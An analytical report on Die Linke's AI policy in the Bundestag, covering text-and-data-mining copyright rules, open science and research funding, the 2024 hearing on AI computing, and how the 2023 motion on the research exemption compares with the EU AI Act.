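Since 2021 German copyright law has allowed anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining. Authors can object to mining for non-scientific purposes, but the objection must be machine-readable if the work is online. An author may not know how to write such an objection, and a company's software may not check for it.

In 2023 Sitte and colleagues accepted this arrangement but wanted to fix it. They asked the government to evaluate the rules soon and work towards a practical, uniform way of objecting. Sitte did not mention copyright when she presented the motion to the digital committee. According to the Deutscher Bundestag transcript, Parsa Marvi of the SPD said the proposal was the right idea but not enough, and wanted the EU's AI law itself to make developers disclose their use of protected works. Anna Christmann, speaking for the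 government, preferred to keep copyright separate from the AI law and pointed to a review of the EU copyright directive in 2026.

By March 2026, after Sitte had left parliament, the party wanted to reverse the rule. Lemke and colleagues asked for prior consent and appropriate payment whenever a generative AI system trains on protected works, so that an author's silence would no longer count as permission. They also wanted associations to be able to sue on behalf of authors, and asked the government to consider earmarked levies on AI providers. They argued that lawmakers had designed the mining rules mainly for other uses, and that existing copyright law does not address cases where AI output displaces the people whose work the AI was trained on.

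The argument about displacement is a good one, because an exception for counting words in a million novels does not obviously justify a product that competes with novelists. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) shows that the Greens agreed with the focus on creators' rights. However, the digital committee and the committee for culture and media both recommended rejecting the motion.

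### What consent would mean for an open training dataset

Suppose a university wants to build an open collection of ten million German texts. Two million are free to use, including old books, laws and openly licensed articles. Copyright protects the other eight million. These figures are invented.

If authors can opt out and one in ten does, 7.2 million protected texts remain, for a total of 9.2 million. If authors must agree first, the university has to find them and ask, and many have abandoned their blogs or never answer. If it gets consent for one text in twenty, it has 400,000 protected texts and a total of 2.4 million, and at €5 a text it pays €2 million. A model trained on this collection would learn a lot about old literature and administrative German but little about how people write today.

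The smaller collection could let the university share more texts, 2.4 million instead of two million. The mining exception allows copying for analysis but not publication, so under the opt-out rule the university could publish only links to most of the protected texts. An author who gives consent can also allow publication.

Authors would have less reason to agree to an open collection than to a contract with one company, however, because an open collection gives their work to every AI developer at once. Large companies can also buy material that the university cannot. Wikimedia Deutschland mentions AI developers' contracts with the online forum Reddit and the publisher Axel Springer. A consent rule could therefore strengthen the companies that a data commons is supposed to weaken. The 2023 motion would have allowed objections only to non-scientific mining, whereas the 2026 demand contains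 no exception for research.

The levy is easier to combine with a commons. Germany already charges one on copiers and storage media to compensate authors for private copies. A levy on AI providers' revenue would leave the texts open, take most from the largest companies and cost a university project almost nothing. But it would pay authors without asking their permission, and Lemke and colleagues want authors to control how their works are used as well as share in the revenue.

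## Open science applied to AI research

Universities produce much of the text and data that a commons could hold, and taxpayers have usually paid for the work. Die Linke argued that everyone should therefore be able to read and reuse the results, and that universities need secure funding of their own to keep those results available.

### Open access and basic funding

Die Linke set out its position in answers to an election questionnaire from the German Initiative for Network Information (DINI), an association of libraries, media centres, computing centres and learned societies. The document, *Wahlprüfstein DIE LINKE*, is undated but almost certainly comes from the 2017 federal election, because DINI refers in one question to an advisory council's recommendation for a national research data infrastructure, which the federal and state governments agreed to build in 2018. The answers are unsigned,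 but Sitte may well have helped to write them, as she was one of the party's main research politicians.

Die Linke wanted open access to become the standard for publicly funded research, with matching changes to grant conditions. It also wanted to strengthen authors' right to republish their articles. German copyright law lets researchers put an accepted manuscript online twelve months after a journal has published it, even if they have signed away their rights. The right excludes commercial use and research funded from a university's basic budget. Die Linke wanted to shorten the wait to six months and remove both exclusions.

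The party's open-access strategy covered research data as well as publications. The party asked for public funding for research databases and registers in every discipline, since the natural sciences and engineering had received most of the attention. Its answers do not mention software or AI models, so applying them to AI goes beyond what the party wrote.

Die Linke wanted to raise universities' basic funding by more than €5 billion because keeping research open costs money. It pointed out that somebody has to maintain, run and develop digital infrastructure, and that this costs more in staff and materials than in investment. A three-year grant can pay for a dataset, but once it ends there may be nobody left to correct errors or renew the server. A university short of money also has more reason to accept contracts from companies that want to keep the results to themselves.

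### What others need to repeat an AI study

For example, a university team might train a model to read handwritten parish registers and report that it misreads 3% of the words. Another team could check that figure in an afternoon if it had the model's weights and the test pages.

To judge how reliable the figure is, the second team also needs the training data. If pages by the same clerk appear in both the training set and the test set, the model may have learned that clerk's handwriting and do much worse on registers from the next village. To repeat the training, the team also needs the code, the software versions and settings such as how many times the model went through the data and how much it adjusted its weights at each step. Training usually starts from random numbers, so a second run will produce a slightly different model. Careful researchers therefore report results for several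 runs and how many other settings they tried.

*Yes, we are open* adds documentation of the resources a model consumes to this list. It also recommends being as open as possible and as closed as necessary, because patient data and power station control systems need protection.

Old parish registers raise few legal problems, but a hospital cannot publish patient records, and a linguist with permission to analyse copyrighted novels may not be allowed to share them. *Yes, we are open* proposes expanding public regional computing centres that can also process closed data securely. A team repeating a study could then send its code to the data and take away only the results. This works for privacy and often for copyright, but it does not help when a company owns the model. If researchers study a chatbot through its maker's website, the company can change the chatbot at any time, and then nobody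 can repeat the experiment.

The other obstacle is a lack of computing power. At a Bundestag hearing in 2024, the computer scientist Kristian Kersting compared the 700 graphics processors in his centre's supercomputer with 10,000 at Meta. Boris Hollas, another computer scientist, warned that training a large language model would occupy a research supercomputer for weeks and leave doctoral students waiting. Few universities would give up that much computing time to check somebody else's result.

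### What the AI commission recommended

The AI commission's project group on work, education and research said little about open science. Its majority recommended longer-term funding programmes that give special weight to socially relevant aims, according to a summary of its provisional results that the Deutscher Bundestag published in September 2020. Examples included AI that helps pupils with learning difficulties and systems that take over work in dangerous places. The majority also wanted social scientists to study how people use new systems, and the public to have access to AI development through citizen science, in which amateurs take part in research.

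The group did not ask researchers to publish their code, data or models. But it left general questions about data to the full commission, which did recommend promoting open data. The summary excludes dissenting opinions, so it does not show what Tatti and Butollo, Die Linke's members in the group, thought about open AI research.

The majority's recommendations do overlap with the party's case on funding. The group wanted more teaching staff and much better laboratories and computer rooms, which universities cannot sustain on short-term grants alone.

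### Sitte's questions at the 2024 hearing

The research committee held its hearing on the CDU/CSU motion, which Die Linke later voted against, on 15 May 2024. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024), Sitte asked how Europe could develop AI without depending on American or Chinese models. She cited the government's expert commission on research and innovation, with which she did not always agree. The commission had called European open-source foundation models especially important and said they needed political support.

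Jörg Bienert, the president of the German AI association KI-Bundesverband, replied that the research was excellent but lacked funding. He said Jupiter, the supercomputer then under construction in Jülich, would be busy with other science. A 260-page plan described a separate AI computer on which researchers, start-ups and established companies would develop large open-source models. Bienert said the economics ministry had commissioned the plan and received it well, but then found no money for it. He added that a publicly funded project had already built a small open language model, which came late because the computer in Jülich was not available.

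Katharina Morik, an emeritus professor at TU Dortmund, wanted to build on Germany's existing AI centres and asked for a common fund so that they could work together without applying separately for each project. She also said that Germany now needed open source, open data and open services to make its achievements available to everyone. She told a Green member that her best postdoctoral researchers had left for America because German universities offered them only temporary contracts. This supports Die Linke's argument for basic funding, because a university can hardly fund permanent jobs from three-year grants.

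Sitte then suggested a kind of CERN for AI, modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. It would provide computing power mainly for public research but also for companies and start-ups. She pointed out to those who thought this too expensive that the state was spending almost €10 billion on a single company in Magdeburg. She meant the chipmaker Intel, which later cancelled its factory there.

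Wolfgang Nagel, a specialist in high-performance computing at TU Dresden, advised against planning such a centre. He expected that in five years nobody would be talking about the very largest systems. Researchers would download large open-source models and refine them with specialist knowledge, and medium-sized computers would be enough for that. He thought Germany would gain more by bringing its AI researchers together with the national research data infrastructure, which had about €1 billion in funding.

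Sitte asked what this would mean for energy use. Nagel predicted that better methods would need fewer resources, but Sitte replied that she wanted to pursue savings actively rather than wait for them to happen.

Nagel's advice suits most university projects, such as the model for parish registers. But somebody has to train the large model that everyone else refines. If only foreign companies do, German researchers depend on them to keep publishing the weights and usually cannot examine the training data. A public centre could publish everything, so Sitte's idea is better for reproducible research, though more expensive. Nagel's forecast about size has not come true so far, as the plans for an AI gigafactory show.

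In October 2025 the European Commission proposed a plan similar to Sitte's idea. In a question that the Bundesregierung (2025) answered that December, the Greens described it as a virtual European institute that would pool computing power and data for AI in science. But Die Linke's motion of March 2026 opposed the gigafactory. This does not strictly contradict Sitte's position, because she had wanted a computer mainly for public research.

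### The research exemption in the 2023 motion

The EU's draft AI law exempted systems developed and used solely for scientific research. In June 2023 Sitte and colleagues asked the government to support removing this exemption for any system that people outside the research institutions involved could use. They also wanted the law to treat all foundation models as high-risk.

Questions that Sitte and her group put to the government that summer suggest a reason. The group asked how the law would distinguish research from a commercial launch, given that people described ChatGPT as a research prototype although OpenAI had put it on the market. The Bundesregierung (2023) replied that it could not yet say. It welcomed the exemption in principle and expected researchers to follow their profession's standards, including those on reproducibility that Die Linke had raised. It said it would later examine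 whether the exemption should end when a system moves into commercial use.

The concern was reasonable, since without a limit a company could call its product an experiment and avoid the rules. But on this report's reading, the wording conflicts with open science. The Bundestag transcript shows that Sitte did not discuss the problem when she presented the motion to the digital committee.

Suppose a university trains a foundation model. The exemption applies as long as only the project's members use the model. If the university publishes the weights, as a strict open-science rule would require, anyone can use the model and the exemption ends. The model then counts as high-risk because it is a foundation model. Under the motion, an authority would also have to check it before it went on the market. Sitte and her group asked the government whether uploading open-source software to a public repository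 counts as putting it on the market, and received no clear answer.

The phrase "outside the research institutions involved" is a bigger problem, because a laboratory that wants to repeat the study independently is by definition not involved. If the university lets that laboratory use the model, the university loses the exemption, even if nobody else sees the weights. Its safest course would be to keep the model secret, which is the opposite of what Die Linke had told DINI it wanted. A small change would have solved most of this. The exemption could have continued for non-commercial sharing among researchers and ended when somebody offered the model as a product.

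### What the AI Act says

The final AI Act of 2024 is more favourable to open research. It keeps the exemption for systems and models that serve only scientific research, and the exemption still applies when an outside laboratory receives a copy. Most other duties begin when someone supplies a system or model in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, roughly what the motion called foundation models. It does not automatically class them as high-risk. A provider that releases a model under a free licence and publishes its weights, architecture and information on use does not have to prepare the technical documentation required of other providers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These rules have applied since August 2025.

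The table compares the two for a foundation model.

| What happens to the model | 2023 motion | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Only the project's members use it for research | Exempt | Exempt |
| An outside laboratory receives it to repeat the study | High-risk | Exempt if research remains the only purpose |
| A university publishes the weights under a free licence | High-risk | Exempt or lighter duties, depending on purpose and commercial activity |
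| A company offers it to the public as a "research prototype" | High-risk | Duties for general-purpose models |

The Act's concession for open models does not cover those that pose a systemic risk, which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If each of the 700 processors Kersting mentioned performed 150 trillion useful operations a second, they would need about three years to reach that threshold, so it is a concern for few universities.

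The Act therefore removes most of the conflict in the motion. It also deals with the ChatGPT problem, since a chatbot for the general public is not solely for research. But its idea of openness falls short of what researchers need. The second team in the parish-register example could not tell from a summary of the training data whether the same clerk appears in both sets.

### The case for strict rules and the vote

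In the motion, Sitte and colleagues argued that AI could discriminate against children, people with disabilities, migrants without permanent residence and people on benefits. They wanted high standards of transparency and a right to correction. According to the motion, committee hearings had shown that the suppliers of generative AI had the most extensive technical means of complying with regulation. This is true of OpenAI but not of a university, and the motion does not distinguish between the two.

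A good reason to regulate a foundation model itself is that a hospital adapting it may have no way of finding a bias that entered during training. Rules that apply only to the final use therefore burden the people who know least about the model. This reason is weaker for a fully open model, because outsiders can inspect its data and test its weights.

The government told Die Linke that foundation models should not count as high-risk because they have no specific purpose. The CDU/CSU made much the same objection. It also opposed the motion's complete ban on emotion recognition, citing a health project with autistic children in southern Germany. The Greens wanted a more flexible solution for foundation models. The AfD feared that the risk classes would become too expensive for small companies and start-ups.

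The FDP objected most strongly. It warned that the motion would make it impossible to develop foundation models in Europe, and it rejected what it called stricter regulation of AI research centres, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023). The objection about research centres was partly right, because the motion would not have affected research inside a university but would have burdened a centre that wanted to share its model. The warning about Europe went too far, since a high-risk system is legal if it meets the requirements. However, nobody can test the prediction because the rule never came into force.

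In the digital committee on 8 November 2023, the SPD, CDU/CSU, Greens, FDP and AfD voted to recommend rejecting the motion, which only Die Linke supported. The legal affairs committee voted the same way that day.

### The Weizenbaum papers of 2025

In March 2025 the Weizenbaum Institute, Wikimedia and the Berlin University Alliance, an association of Berlin's universities, held a conference on open science and AI. More than 100 people from research, politics and public administration took part. The conference led to two papers in September, *Yes, we are open* and the Weizenbaum Institute's *Offenheit neu verhandeln*, a list of demands to politicians. The second paper cites the AI commission's 2020 results. Its authors do not all agree on every point and do not speak for their institutions.

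These proposals start from the same principle as Die Linke, that public money requires transparency. They would require public bodies to prefer AI that is open source, from the training data to the software, if it allows local data processing and democratic control. Public bodies should also plan how to leave the closed systems they already use. Public model hubs would provide trustworthy models for schools and courts, and open platforms would let others evaluate AI systems.

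The papers also come close to the party's argument about basic funding. *Offenheit neu verhandeln* treats maintenance and work on data as central tasks and calls for long-term funding to supplement project grants. It also proposes a solidarity fund for open infrastructure, with contributions from the state, private users and companies. This goes further than the DINI answers, in which Die Linke relied on public budgets, by making companies that profit from open software help pay for it.

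Sitte wants to actively save energy, and the paper similarly calls for sustainability to be a testable criterion in research funding and public purchasing. It favours smaller models, which is closer to Nagel's position than to Sitte's idea of a CERN for AI.

*Yes, we are open* and *Offenheit neu verhandeln* differ from the 2023 motion in how they would regulate openness. *Yes, we are open* recommends deciding case by case who may use which data or models and for what purpose, and testing new rules in supervised trials. *Offenheit neu verhandeln* asks lawmakers to draw on the experience of open-science and open-source communities. Neither approach fits the motion's rule, which would treat every foundation model as high-risk and end the research exemption as soon as an outsider can use the system.
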